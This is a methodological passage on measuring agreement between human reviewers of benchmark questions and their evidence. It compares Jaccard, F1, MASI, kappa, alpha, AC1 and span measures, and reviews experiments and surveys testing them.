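If reviewer A marks sentences 3 and 4, and reviewer B marks 3, 4 and 5, exact match scores the pair 0, the same score it gives two reviewers who marked opposite ends of the passage. Several other measures give partial credit for the overlap.

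**Jaccard overlap** is the number of sentences both reviewers marked divided by the number that at least one of them marked. Here it is 2/3, or 0.67.

**F1**, also known as the Dice coefficient, is twice the number of shared sentences divided by the total number of marks. A made two marks and B made three, including both of A's, so F1 is 4/5, or 0.80. F1 is also the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which are used to evaluate search systems. If A's marks serve as the key, two of B's three marks are correct, for a precision of 0.67, and B found everything in the key, for a recall of 1. Either reviewer's marks can serve as the key because, as *RLIMS-P* explains for a text-mining project, swapping their roles only swaps precision and recall, which leaves F1 unchanged.

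**MASI** multiplies Jaccard overlap by a factor for how the two sets are related. The factor is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but neither contains the other, and 0 if they share nothing. A's set lies inside B's, so MASI is 0.67 × 0.67 = 0.44. Passonneau (2006) applied MASI to labelled summaries in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*.

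| A marks | B marks | Exact match | Jaccard | F1 | MASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 3, 4 | 4, 5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 3, 4 | 8, 9 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

F1 equals 2J / (1 + J), where J is Jaccard overlap, so the two always rank pairs of sets in the same order, but F1 is higher for partial overlap. MASI also penalises a pair of sets less when one contains the other than when each includes sentences the other lacks. This suits evidence fairly well, since some people mark the bare minimum and others include context. But no overlap measure shows whether sentence 5 was needed. If it was, A's evidence is incomplete, but otherwise the reviewers may agree entirely about why the answer is right.

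The name MASI doesn't always refer to the same formula. Artstein and Poesio describe it as a product of two distances, but Passonneau multiplies two similarities, and the distance is 1 minus that product. For A and B, the first version gives a distance of 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.11 and the second gives 1 − 0.44 = 0.56. The first is more lenient than Jaccard and the second is stricter, so a paper that reports MASI should give the formula.

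### Chance baselines for evidence

Krippendorff's alpha can use any of these measures. The general formula is alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). For yes/no answers, each disagreement counts as 1. For evidence, each pair of sets instead gets a distance, such as 1 minus their Jaccard overlap. Artstein and Poesio require only that identical sets have a distance of zero. Observed disagreement is the average distance between the sets that two reviewers marked for the same question. Expected disagreement is the average distance between any two sets in the collection, regardless of question or reviewer.

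Four questions are enough to show the calculation.

| Question | A marks | B marks | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 0.00 |

The average overlap is 0.54, so observed disagreement is 0.46. The average overlap across all 28 pairs of the eight sets is 0.18, mostly because the reviewers often marked sentence 1. So expected disagreement is 0.82, and alpha is 1 − 0.46/0.82 = 0.44.

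This calculation treats sentence 1 of one passage as the same as sentence 1 of another. If each question has its own passage, a builder could just as reasonably count them as different sentences. Sets from different questions then never overlap, so expected disagreement rises to 0.92 and alpha to 0.50. With hundreds of questions, expected disagreement would be almost 1, and alpha would be almost the same as the uncorrected average overlap. Artstein and Poesio saw this in a study where people marked the stretch of dialogue that a word such as "that" referred to. The stretches for different words rarely overlapped, so alpha was close to the uncorrected figure.

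The choice matters when reviewers favor certain positions. Suppose two reviewers read nothing, mark sentence 1 on a random 80% of questions, and mark some other sentence on the rest. They will mark the same sentence about 64% of the time. Alpha is about 0.64 if each passage's sentences count as distinct, and about 0 if sentences are compared by position. The position-based figure is the right one for these reviewers, but it can be too low for honest ones. News articles tend to put the main facts at the top, so two people may correctly mark the first sentence again and again. Their agreement will count for less, much as agreement on a very common yes adds little to kappa.

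Shuffling gives a baseline for any measure, including F1 and exact match. The builder compares A's evidence for one question with B's evidence for a different question, repeats this for many mismatched pairs, and uses the average as the agreement expected by chance. The four questions above allow twelve such pairs, with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.125, so the corrected figure is (0.54 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125) = 0.48. If several questions share a passage, shuffling among those questions is a better test of whether the reviewers chose evidence for the specific question or just marked whatever looked important.

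The choice of distance measure can matter far more than the choice of baseline. For the same set of marks in the dialogue study, Artstein and Poesio got an alpha of 0.45 with Jaccard distance and 0.55 with Dice. When they measured how far apart the boundaries of the marked stretches lay in the whole dialogue, alpha rose to 0.998 for the beginnings and 0.999 for the ends. People had looked near the word in question, so their marks were close together compared with the length of the dialogue. When Artstein and Poesio measured each boundary from the word itself, alpha fell to 0.167 and 0.122, little better than marking text at a fixed distance from the word.

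Artstein and Poesio recommend alpha for judgements that consist of sets, but warn that the usual thresholds for a good score don't apply. James likewise finds no standard scale for interpreting F1 and other measures of agreement on marked text. Passonneau argues that how much agreement is enough depends on what the data is for. An average overlap of 0.7 is worrying for a benchmark that scores systems on the exact sentences they cite, but it may be good enough where the evidence only helps a human check the answer.

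### Why kappa approaches F1 in long documents

Another approach is to treat every sentence as a small yes/no question: did the reviewer mark it or not? Kappa then works as it does for answers. The four counts are a (sentences both reviewers marked), b (only A), c (only B) and d (neither). In terms of these counts,

kappa = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

Most sentences in a long document are irrelevant, so d is large. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by d gives 2(a − bc/d) on top and (a + b)(b/d + 1) + (a + c)(c/d + 1) below. As d grows, every term with d underneath it shrinks to nothing, leaving

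2a / (2a + b + c)

which is F1. Hripcsak and Rothschild published this result in 2005 for cases where nobody can count the joint negatives, such as two internet searches that both fail to return a page. Evans (2025), in *F-measure*, demonstrates it with a table in which a is 227, b is 31 and c is 50. With d at 192, kappa is 0.675 and F1 is 0.849. Evans then raises d in steps to 39,992, and kappa climbs to within about 0.001 of F1.

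The same happens to A's sentences 3 and 4 and B's sentences 3, 4 and 5 when the passage around them gets longer.

| Sentences in the passage | Same decision on a sentence | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.615 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.737 | 0.800 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.795 | 0.800 |

F1 is the "agreement on yes" figure from yes/no questions, with "marked" in place of "yes". It leaves out the joint negatives, whereas the 0.99 in the table comes mostly from the 97 irrelevant sentences that neither annotator marked.

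A builder can report F1 without worrying much about chance for long documents, but not for short passages. If two reviewers each mark a share p of the sentences at random, their expected F1 is about p. That is 0.02 for two sentences in a hundred, 0.20 for two in ten, and 0.50 if they mark half the sentences. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a comparison of kappa-like measures, places F1's neutral point at about 0.5 and proposes rescaling it to run from −1 to 1. Zero on the new scale matches chance agreement only if reviewers mark about half the sentences, which would be unusual for evidence.

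### Free-form spans

Some review forms let people highlight any stretch of text, so there is no fixed list of sentences to compare. James describes a common method for scoring such spans, which calculates F1 over whole spans and counts a span as shared only if both boundaries match. If A highlights sentences 3–4 as one span and B highlights 3–5, they share no span and F1 is 0. F1 is 0.80 if the sentences are counted separately, so readers need to know which unit a paper counted to interpret its F1 score.

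Unitizing alpha compares spans by length. *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua* (Krippendorff, 2014) sets out a version in which the difference between two overlapping spans is the length of text that only one reviewer marked. If the reviewers also gave the spans different labels, the overlapping part adds to the difference. Expected disagreement is calculated by pairing every span with every other one, regardless of position or reviewer, and averaging the difference over all the ways the two could overlap. For spans of lengths x and y with the same label, this average is (x² + y²) / (x + y).

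If A and B marked nothing else, their spans have lengths 2 and 3. The observed difference is 1, the expected difference is (4 + 9) / 5 = 2.6, and alpha is 1 − 1/2.6 = 0.62. The calculation leaves out unmarked text, so the result is the same whether the passage has ten sentences or a hundred. Krippendorff also gives a version that covers the whole text and measures how well the reviewers separated relevant from irrelevant stretches. In a worked example with two observers and nine spans with nominal labels, the version for marked spans gives 0.49 and the whole-text version gives 0.34.

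Builders who use unitizing alpha should cite the exact version, because the measure has changed. Krippendorff's first proposal, from 1995, calculated the distance between two reviewers' spans by squaring the lengths of the parts that didn't overlap. Artstein and Poesio point out that when one reviewer's span covers parts of two neighbouring spans from the other, the distance is, oddly, smallest if the long span is centred over the pair and larger if it lines up with one of them. Krippendorff later published a simpler version, then withdrew it after researchers in Caen found that it didn't respond to some disagreements.

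Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier, members of that group, proposed an alternative measure, gamma, in *The Unified and Holistic Method Gamma for Inter-annotator Agreement Measure and Alignment* (2015). They argue that a measure should first match A's spans to B's. Gamma looks for the pairing with the least total disagreement in position and label, where unpaired spans add to the total. It then compares that total with the disagreement expected from random rearrangements of the reviewers' own spans. *Inter Coder Agreement Measures* provides software for both gamma and unitizing alpha.

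Mathet and Widlöcher (2016), in *Évaluation des annotations*, show that gamma detects disagreements that kappa misses. In their example, two people annotate a text ten units long. In the first case, Alex marks three adjoining spans where Suzan marks a single long one, and they label a later span differently. In the second case, they mark the same four spans and differ on only one label. Kappa, calculated after cutting the text into small pieces, is 0.80 in the first case and 0.65 in the second. Gamma is −0.03 in the first and 0.69 in the second. They conclude that nobody should use kappa on text cut into pieces.

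That conclusion is too strong when the spans mark supporting evidence. If the number of spans carries meaning, as when people count the arguments in an essay, Alex and Suzan disagree badly and gamma should reflect that. But a benchmark question usually needs a record of which text supports the answer, and that record is the same whether an annotator highlights three adjoining sentences as one span or as three. Sentence-level F1 would be the same too, as it should be. Gamma makes more sense where each span marks a separate step in the reasoning.

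### Sentences, paragraphs and words

All of these figures can change with the unit that annotators mark. Suppose sentences 3, 4 and 5 are in the same paragraph, and sentence 5 has 60 words while each of the others has 10.

| Unit | A marks | B marks | Exact match | Jaccard | F1 | MASI | Unitizing alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 1 | 1 (the same) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
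| Sentence | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Word | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Agreement by paragraph is perfect because it ignores which sentences the reviewers marked within a paragraph. Two reviewers who marked completely different sentences in the same paragraph would also score 1. Comparing paragraphs also makes chance agreement more likely. If a passage has two paragraphs and each reviewer picks one at random, they will match half the time, just as with random yes/no answers.

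Measuring agreement by word has the opposite problem, because it counts trivial differences in highlighting as disagreements. In Artstein and Poesio's dialogue study, nine of ten people ended one stretch at the same word, but some started it at "so", others at "we", "ship" or "one". Sentences are usually a reasonable compromise for evidence, provided the review form and the scoring use the same unit. If reviewers pick sentences but agreement is scored by paragraph, the figure will nearly always be higher even though the reviewing is no better.

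Reviewers are less likely to choose identical sets of sentences when the passage is longer. With 95% agreement on each sentence, the chance of identical sets falls from 0.60 in a ten-sentence passage to 0.36 in one of twenty. The real decline is probably gentler, since many sentences in a long passage are plainly irrelevant and reviewers seldom differ on those. Long evidence sets also make exact matches less likely. Artstein and Poesio had 18 people link expressions that refer to the same thing, and almost nobody found every mention. When complete sets had to match, a kappa-type measure fell from 0.63 to 0.48. Alpha with partial credit rose slightly, from 0.66 to 0.69.

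Partial credit depends on set size too. If one reviewer marks the same sentences as another plus one extra, their Jaccard overlap is 0.50 when the other marked one sentence and 0.91 when the other marked ten. Pooling all sentences before calculating F1 gives more weight to questions with a lot of evidence, while averaging F1 over questions weights each question equally. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2024), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, compared passages selected by GPT-4 with those selected by people and reported an average precision of 0.40, recall of 0.75 and F1 of 0.47. The reported F1 is lower than 0.52, the harmonic mean of the average precision and recall, because it averages the F1 scores of individual claims.

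Pooling can also hide a low kappa in one part of the data. With yes/no answers, 90% agreement gave a kappa of 0.80 in the evenly divided set and 0.44 in the skewed one. Mathet and Widlöcher show that two pages with these same values score 0.76 when combined. In a benchmark that mixes short passages, where reviewers mark half the sentences, with long ones, where they mark a tenth, pooling would hide the lower kappa on the long passages in the same way.

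Some questions have no evidence to mark, for example when the right answer is "no" because the passage never mentions the subject. If both reviewers mark nothing, Jaccard and F1 become zero divided by zero. Counting these cases as perfect matches is sensible if the form included "no supporting sentence" as an explicit option, as it did in Xing and colleagues' study. Without that option, a blank field could mean that the reviewer skipped the task. Either way, the report should give the number of such questions, because a set with many of them can have a high average overlap even though reviewers marked very little evidence.

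### When more than one set of evidence is enough

Suppose sentences 2 and 8 both give the year of an earthquake. Reviewer A marks sentence 2 and reviewer B marks sentence 8. Both have found sufficient evidence, yet exact match, Jaccard, F1 and MASI are all 0. Unitizing alpha and gamma don't help, because the two spans lie in different places. None of these measures distinguishes this case from one where B marked an irrelevant sentence.

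Partly overlapping sets are harder to spot. PolitiHop, the fact-checking dataset that Xing and colleagues used, sometimes stores several evidence sets for one claim, such as passages {8, 10} and {6, 7, 8}. For such claims, they picked one set at random. A reviewer or a system that returned {6, 7, 8} would have an F1 of 1 if that set had been picked and 0.40 if the other had. The low precision of GPT-4's selections may be partly due to this random choice, although GPT-4 also selected more passages than people did, about five per claim compared with three.

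One remedy is to ask reviewers to mark every sentence that would be enough to prove the answer. This makes the sets comparable in principle, but people rarely find every such sentence, as the study with 18 annotators showed. The marked sets also don't show whether two sentences each prove the answer or prove it only together.

Builders can instead store each sufficient set separately and score a reviewer against the closest one. This keeps the distinction, and B gets full credit for sentence 8. It also makes chance matches more common, since a random pair of sentences has two chances in 45 of matching one of two stored pairs. A shuffled baseline has to use the same closest-match rule, or it will understate chance agreement.

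Linguists met a similar problem with pronouns. In one of Artstein and Poesio's dialogues, some annotators linked "it" to the phrase "engine E2", while others linked it to an earlier pronoun for the same engine, even though they agreed about the meaning. Passonneau compared the whole chain of expressions that refer to the engine, so that a link to any of them counted as the same answer. Benchmark builders could group equivalent passages in the same way, but someone would have to decide which passages are equivalent, and that decision would also need to be checked.

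The simplest approach may be to ask a third reviewer whether each set of marked sentences justifies the answer on its own. In the hundred-question example, the reviewers gave the same answer but marked different evidence on 36 questions. If the third reviewer accepted both sets on 20 of them, the builders could report that the reviewers gave the same answer with identical or equally sufficient evidence on 74 questions, alongside the stricter 54. Because the third reviewer's judgement is yes or no, a second person can repeat it independently and the builders can measure agreement on it in the ordinary way. The third reviewer should also read the rest of the passage, because it may contain an unmarked sentence that contradicts the answer.

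## Experiments that test agreement measures against known answers

The same hundred pairs of answers gave a kappa of 0.44 and an AC1 of 0.88, and arithmetic alone can't show which is closer to the truth. Testing that requires giving reviewers items with known answers, then counting how often they agreed because they knew the answer and how often they agreed by chance. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) did this in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, using people who judged the lengths of bars on a screen. Percent agreement tracked the study's measure of true reliability best, and pi, kappa and alpha tracked it worst. How far that result applies to benchmark questions depends on how the study defined true reliability and on how its raters guessed.

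### Three hundred people judging bars

More than 300 people in 53 Asian, European and North American cities took part online. They picked the longest of two, four, six or eight bars. The longest bar was one to eight pixels longer than the second longest, and this difference set the difficulty. Any other bars were so short that people chose them only 2.86% of the time, which meant that people who had to guess were nearly always guessing between the two longest. The right answers were split 50:50, 75:25 or 99:1 between the two main categories.

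The team matched 19,900 judgements into 9,950 pairs. They drew 384 "rating sessions" of 100 pairs each from these, four sessions for every combination of number of categories, difficulty and skew, so the average pair appears about four times. Participants gave roughly 58 judgements each, so a session usually mixes several people's work and doesn't show how two particular reviewers behave over a long set.

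Zhao and colleagues calculated true reliability by subtracting twice the rate of agreement on the wrong bar from the observed agreement. They doubled it because two people who both guess between two bars are as likely to match on the right bar as on the wrong one, so each wrong match implies one lucky right match. In an average session, people agreed on 68.5% of items and chose the same wrong bar on 6.5%, which gives a true reliability of 0.555.

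The next table compares seven measures with that target. I_r, which Perreault and Leigh proposed in 1989, is the square root of S. "Variance explained" is the share of the session-to-session variation in true reliability that a linear fit on the measure accounts for. "Average error" is the average absolute difference between the measure and the target.

| Measure | Variance explained | Mean | Average error | At 50:50 | At 75:25 | At 99:1 |
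|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reliability | | 0.555 | | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Percent agreement | 0.84 | 0.685 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| AC1 | 0.72 | 0.600 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| S | 0.69 | 0.556 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| I_r | 0.60 | 0.726 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.31 | 0.241 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.240 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
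| Scott's pi | 0.31 | 0.237 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

Kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.04 as the answers became more skewed, while true reliability stayed at about 0.56. Skew accounted for almost as much of the variation in kappa (0.29) as true reliability did (0.31). Zhao and colleagues conclude that screening data with kappa, pi or alpha systematically favours sets with evenly divided answers.

### How much of the result is built in

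The target is observed agreement minus lucky agreement, so percent agreement would correlate with it to some extent whatever the raters did. The published standard deviations between sessions were 0.122 for percent agreement and 0.145 for lucky agreement. If the two had been unrelated, percent agreement would still have explained 0.122² / (0.122² + 0.145²), or 41%, of the variance in the target, which is more than kappa explained. The other measures also start from observed agreement, so they share some of this advantage, but each then subtracts a correction of its own that can weaken the correlation.

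The remaining gap, from 0.41 to 0.84, arises because the raters' lucky agreement rose as their total agreement fell. That pattern follows largely from the arithmetic of guessing. Suppose each rater knows the answer on a share k of the items and tosses a fair coin on the rest. The raters then match on a wrong answer only when both are guessing, and subtracting twice the share of these matches from observed agreement leaves exactly k. Observed agreement is (1 + k²) / 2, which predicts the experiment's average agreement at all eight levels of difficulty to within about 0.015. So people did behave much like coin-tossers when they couldn't see a difference, and under those conditions percent agreement almost has to rise with the target.

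The target is still meaningful despite the overlap. Under the same assumptions, k is twice a rater's accuracy minus 1, so the target measures how often people were right, which the researchers knew independently from the bar lengths. A cleaner test would have calculated the target from half of the pairs and the agreement measures from the other half. Without that split, a session that happened to have many correct matches scored higher on both the target and the agreement measures.

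The definition of the target also explains much of kappa's poor performance. The target, k, is the share of items that one rater knew. When answers are evenly split between two options, kappa equals k², the share that both raters knew. If one rater knew the answer and the other guessed correctly, the target counts the match as reliable, while kappa treats it as chance. In the 32 sessions with two categories and an even split, the target averaged 0.555, while S, pi, kappa, alpha and AC1 all averaged 0.37. Squaring the target session by session also gives an average of 0.37, which can be calculated from its published mean and standard deviation. More than half of kappa's average shortfall of 31 points therefore comes from this difference in definition, which affects every chance-corrected measure except I_r when answers are evenly split between two options.

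The collapse at 99:1 is another example of the kappa paradox. A rater with 78% accuracy, about the average here, can be expected to give the rarer answer correctly less than once in such a session and wrongly about 22 times.

### The results for two answers

Most of the experiment used four or more categories, which matters because I_r, AC1 and S all rise with the number of categories. Overall, S was 0.556 against a target of 0.555, but only because underestimates with two categories (0.40 against 0.54) offset overestimates with eight (0.64 against 0.58). AC1's errors also partly cancelled out.

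Yes/no questions correspond to the 96 sessions with two categories, where true reliability averaged 0.54. Percent agreement averaged 0.70, I_r 0.58, AC1 0.47, S 0.40 and kappa 0.23. I_r was therefore closest on average, although it ranked fourth in the experiment overall. The coin-toss arithmetic explains why. If agreement is (1 + k²) / 2, then S is k², and I_r, which is the square root of S, is k. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless treat I_r as an over-correction. In a later paper by an overlapping team, *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024) say that I_r "has no advantage over S under any circumstance". The two-category averages don't support so strong a statement.

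Percent agreement's lead over S also disappears for yes/no questions. With two possible answers, S is always twice the percent agreement minus 1, so the two measures differ only in scale. They rank any group of yes/no reviews in the same order and explain the same share of variance. The gap of 0.84 to 0.69 arose from comparing sessions with different numbers of categories. For yes/no questions, the experiment gives a benchmark builder no reason to think that either exact match or S is better at telling good reviews from bad.

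### Percent agreement and difficulty

Percent agreement overstated true reliability by 13 points on average, but the error depended heavily on how hard the bars were to tell apart.

| Difference between the bars | True reliability | Percent agreement | AC1 | Kappa | Lucky agreement counted | Chance agreement assumed by kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
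| 5 pixels | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| 3 pixels | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| 1 pixel | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that readers could subtract about 15 points from percent agreement to roughly estimate reliability. By their own figures, this would underestimate reliability for the easiest bars (0.69, when the true value was 0.82) and overestimate it for the hardest (0.37, when the true value was 0.14).

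The experiment's most useful finding may be that luck produced more agreement as the task got harder, as expected, while kappa's correction became slightly smaller (last two columns). Pi's and alpha's corrections also shrank, and AC1's hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the formulas assume raters guess deliberately and as often as possible, when real raters guess reluctantly and only when they have to. Even if expected agreement only sets the zero point of the scale, as Hayes and Krippendorff hold, describing it as the share of matches due to luck would be wrong, by a factor of about thirty for the easiest bars.

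### A different known answer, a different winner

In 2017, Grant, Button and Snook tested five measures on simulated yes/no judgements and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their later article, *Inter-Rater Agreement, Data Reliability, and The Crisis of Confidence in Psychological Research* (Button, Snook and Grant, 2020), reports that kappa and phi, a correlation coefficient for yes/no data, came closest to the criterion, while percent agreement, pi and AC1 did much worse.

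Their criterion was d-prime, which comes from research on how people detect faint signals. It compares how often a rater says yes when the true answer is yes with how often they say yes when it is no. A rater who says yes nine times out of ten without reading the questions does so at the same rate in both cases, so their d-prime is zero. Two such raters get a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.78. On a set where 90% of the true answers are yes, they would agree on the right answer 73% of the time and on the wrong one 9% of the time, so Zhao and colleagues' formula would give them a true reliability of 0.64.

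That formula was reasonable for the bars. The researchers told people nothing about the split, and people had no way to anticipate it, so their guesses probably fell evenly on the two bars. The simulated raters in the d-prime study differed in how readily they said yes as well as in their expertise. The two studies describe different kinds of raters, so their results conflict less than they seem to. For reviewers who are right 95% of the time on both answers, d-prime is about 3.3 whatever the mix of questions. AC1 changes little with the mix, so it follows d-prime better than kappa does for these reviewers, but it follows d-prime badly once reviewers lean towards the common answer. The choice of measure depends on how reviewers answer when unsure, which their agreement figures don't show.

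In an example from Button and colleagues, two observers watch 100 children for signs of cooperation. Both say yes for 70 children, both say no for 10, and they disagree on the other 20. Agreement is 80% and kappa is 0.38, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.62. Button and colleagues subtract the 68% agreement expected by chance, call the remaining 12% the true level of agreement, and judge the data unreliable. But even perfect agreement would leave only 32% after the same subtraction, so 12% is not as low as it looks. More importantly, we would expect the same four counts if 89% of the children really cooperated and each observer was right 89% of the time, tossing a fair coin when unsure. Less skilled observers who tend to say yes could also produce these counts.

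### Simulations without an answer key

Other simulations fix how closely raters agree without defining correct answers. In *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*, Quarfoot and Levine (2016) simulated eight raters scoring 100 items. They drew the first rater's scores from one of six distributions, some even and some skewed, and the other seven raters' scores from a fixed spread around the first rater's. They repeated each combination 500 times and calculated five agreement measures.

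On a nine-point scale with close agreement, alpha ranged from 0.43 for the most skewed distribution to 0.94 when scores clustered at the two extremes. AC2, a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses, stayed between 0.87 and 0.92. By contrast, when the other raters ignored the first rater entirely, alpha and two forms of kappa were close to zero more consistently than AC2 and the Brennan–Prediger coefficient, a relative of S.

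Quarfoot and Levine call alpha and kappa "difficult to trust" on this evidence, and define a good measure as one that gives about the same figure for the same level of agreement, whatever the distribution. But this definition assumes the point in dispute, since alpha's defenders want the figure to drop when nearly all the items have the same score. A formula that always returned 0.9 would also meet the definition. The simulation does show how much the distribution affects kappa, since a value of 0.7 could come from any of five different levels of agreement.

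Their real data are closer to benchmark review. Eight mathematicians, teachers and other experts worked through 12 high-school geometry problems and rated each on 14 traits. For difficulty and novelty, where the ratings were well spread, the measures gave similar figures. For how likely a problem was to foster a positive view of mathematics, alpha and the kappas were between 0.17 and 0.20, while the Brennan–Prediger coefficient and AC2 were 0.61 and 0.71. A reader shown only one of these figures could judge the same ratings poor or fairly good, depending on the measure. With 12 problems, though, the standard errors were often around 0.2.

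Reviewers of medical studies show the same pattern. In *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies*, pairs of reviewers judged how much flaws in published studies might have biased the results. Mean agreement across the areas they assessed ranged from 0.38 to 0.63 before training and from 0.49 to 0.81 afterwards. AC1 and kappa differed most in the area where the ratings were most skewed.

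### Which measures run high

Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2018), in *On the Usefulness of Interrater Reliability Coefficients*, calculated up to 20 measures on each of four public or artificial datasets. The results varied most for four raters' judgments of the credibility of 20 videotaped testimonies, where they ranged from 0.04 ("slight" on a widely used scale of verbal labels) to 0.92 ("almost perfect"). Much of this range comes from mixing measures with different purposes, since some assess whether raters put cases in the same order and others count only identical scores as agreement. When six psychiatrists sorted 30 patients into five diagnoses, the chance-corrected measures all fell between 0.43 and 0.46.

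Percent agreement on those diagnoses was 0.17. Percent agreement can't be lower than kappa if it counts matching pairs of raters, so the software must have counted the patients on whom all six raters agreed, apparently five of 30. The two methods also give different results for three benchmark reviewers. If each is right 95% of the time on yes/no questions and they err independently, any two will agree on 90.5% of questions and all three on 85.8%. An "exact match" rate for more than two reviewers is therefore ambiguous unless the paper specifies whether it counts matching pairs or unanimous answers.

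Zhao and colleagues (2024) ranked measures by how high their values tend to be, using both formulas and 180,000 simulated tables of ratings. For two raters and yes/no answers, the order from the formulas, highest first, is percent agreement, I_r, AC1, S, then alpha and pi, with kappa usually just above alpha. The simulations put kappa above AC1 and S, but only because the tables were random, so the two raters leaned in opposite directions as often as they leaned the same way. Reviewers reading the same questions seldom lean in opposite directions, so the order from the formulas is the better guide for them. With 2,000 yes/no items and between 45% and 55% in each category, kappa, pi, alpha, S and AC1 were statistically indistinguishable. Benchmark builders who can balance their yes and no questions before review will therefore avoid most of the argument over which measure to use.

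The paper warns against choosing AC1 or I_r because they give high figures, or demanding alpha because it gives low ones. It recommends picking two or more measures whose faults do the least harm in the given situation. It reports that some researchers, citing the bar experiment, have begun to publish only percent agreement.

### From bars to benchmark questions

As of late 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the bar experiment or published a direct rebuttal. Advice in AI evaluation has changed little. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on how people evaluate AI agents, still recommends Cohen's kappa for two fixed raters sorting items into categories, and Fleiss's kappa or alpha for larger panels.

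Zhao and colleagues warn that judging bars doesn't represent all tasks. A bar has a definite length, and nobody can misread the question. Two experts reviewing a benchmark question may disagree because its wording is ambiguous, without either of them guessing. They may also lean towards the more common answer when in doubt, which the bar raters couldn't do.

The finding about difficulty probably carries over best, because it depends least on the details of the task. Chance agreement matters little when reviewers know their subject. If two equally good reviewers agree on 90% of yes/no questions and toss fair coins when unsure, the formula that fitted the bars gives a k of 0.89. They would agree on a wrong answer for about 0.3% of questions, and percent agreement would overstate the target by less than one point. On questions so hard that they agree only 60% of the time, k would be 0.45 and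 the overstatement 15 points. A benchmark builder with both easy and hard questions should report agreement separately for each.

Such small numbers hold only if reviewers make their mistakes independently, and the travel questions of HABIT-Bench give reason to doubt this. The two reviewers agreed at least five times on an answer that differed from the key, but independent guessing at their level of agreement would produce fewer than one such match. Correcting for chance cannot remove errors caused by a shared misreading or a wrong key.

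Benchmark builders can measure how often their reviewers agree on a wrong answer by mixing in control questions whose answers they have established another way, such as by calculation or from an official record. With enough of these, they can count the wrong matches, as in the bar experiment, and check whether reviewers' mistakes lean towards the common answer. The control questions have to be as hard as the rest and have the same mix of yes and no answers, or the wrong matches will be a poor guide to the questions whose answers are still in doubt.

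## Surveys and published figures on agreement in dataset papers

Klie and colleagues surveyed 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Of the 298 that used human annotators, only 28 mentioned control questions of this kind, while 156 (52%) reported agreement. Only 54 papers estimated how many of the final labels were wrong, so at least 102 reported agreement but no error rate.

### What 591 papers report

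Klie and colleagues took their papers from the November 2022 version of Papers With Code, a website that listed research datasets, and kept those published at the main computational linguistics venues. Of the 591 papers, 277 reported no human annotation. In 16, people only checked data that software had produced, and in 298, people wrote or labeled the data. The survey covers training data as well as test sets, and it predates the recent wave of benchmarks for chatbots and AI agents. It also leans towards popular datasets, so Klie and colleagues consider their results optimistic. One person classified all the papers, so the survey has no agreement figure of its own. Klie and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the repeated checks they made instead.

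The most common measures were Cohen's kappa, Fleiss's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and percent agreement, followed by F1. The median paper that reported agreement used one measure. About 11% of these papers gave percent agreement alone, which Klie and colleagues advise against. James views percent agreement more favorably, as a useful baseline to report beside a chance-corrected measure. Reporting both is better, because readers can then estimate how skewed the answers were.

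Some recurring errors are simple mislabeling. In ten cases, authors wrote only "kappa" or "IAA" (inter-annotator agreement) without naming the specific measure. Others reported Cohen's kappa, which compares two people, for items that had more than two annotations. Some gave kappa as a percentage, which can be confused with percent agreement. Seven papers used a correlation coefficient, which doesn't measure agreement, because two people's scores can correlate perfectly even if one person always scores two points higher.

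The papers also did little to interpret their agreement figures. About 52% gave the value without comment. Another 27% described it in their own words, which often didn't match the number, and some called values below 0.3 "reasonable". About 16% cited a published scale, and 5% compared their value with those from earlier datasets. Klie and colleagues prefer comparing with earlier datasets and setting a target before labeling starts, but many datasets have no suitable predecessor.

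### Verbal labels and cut-offs

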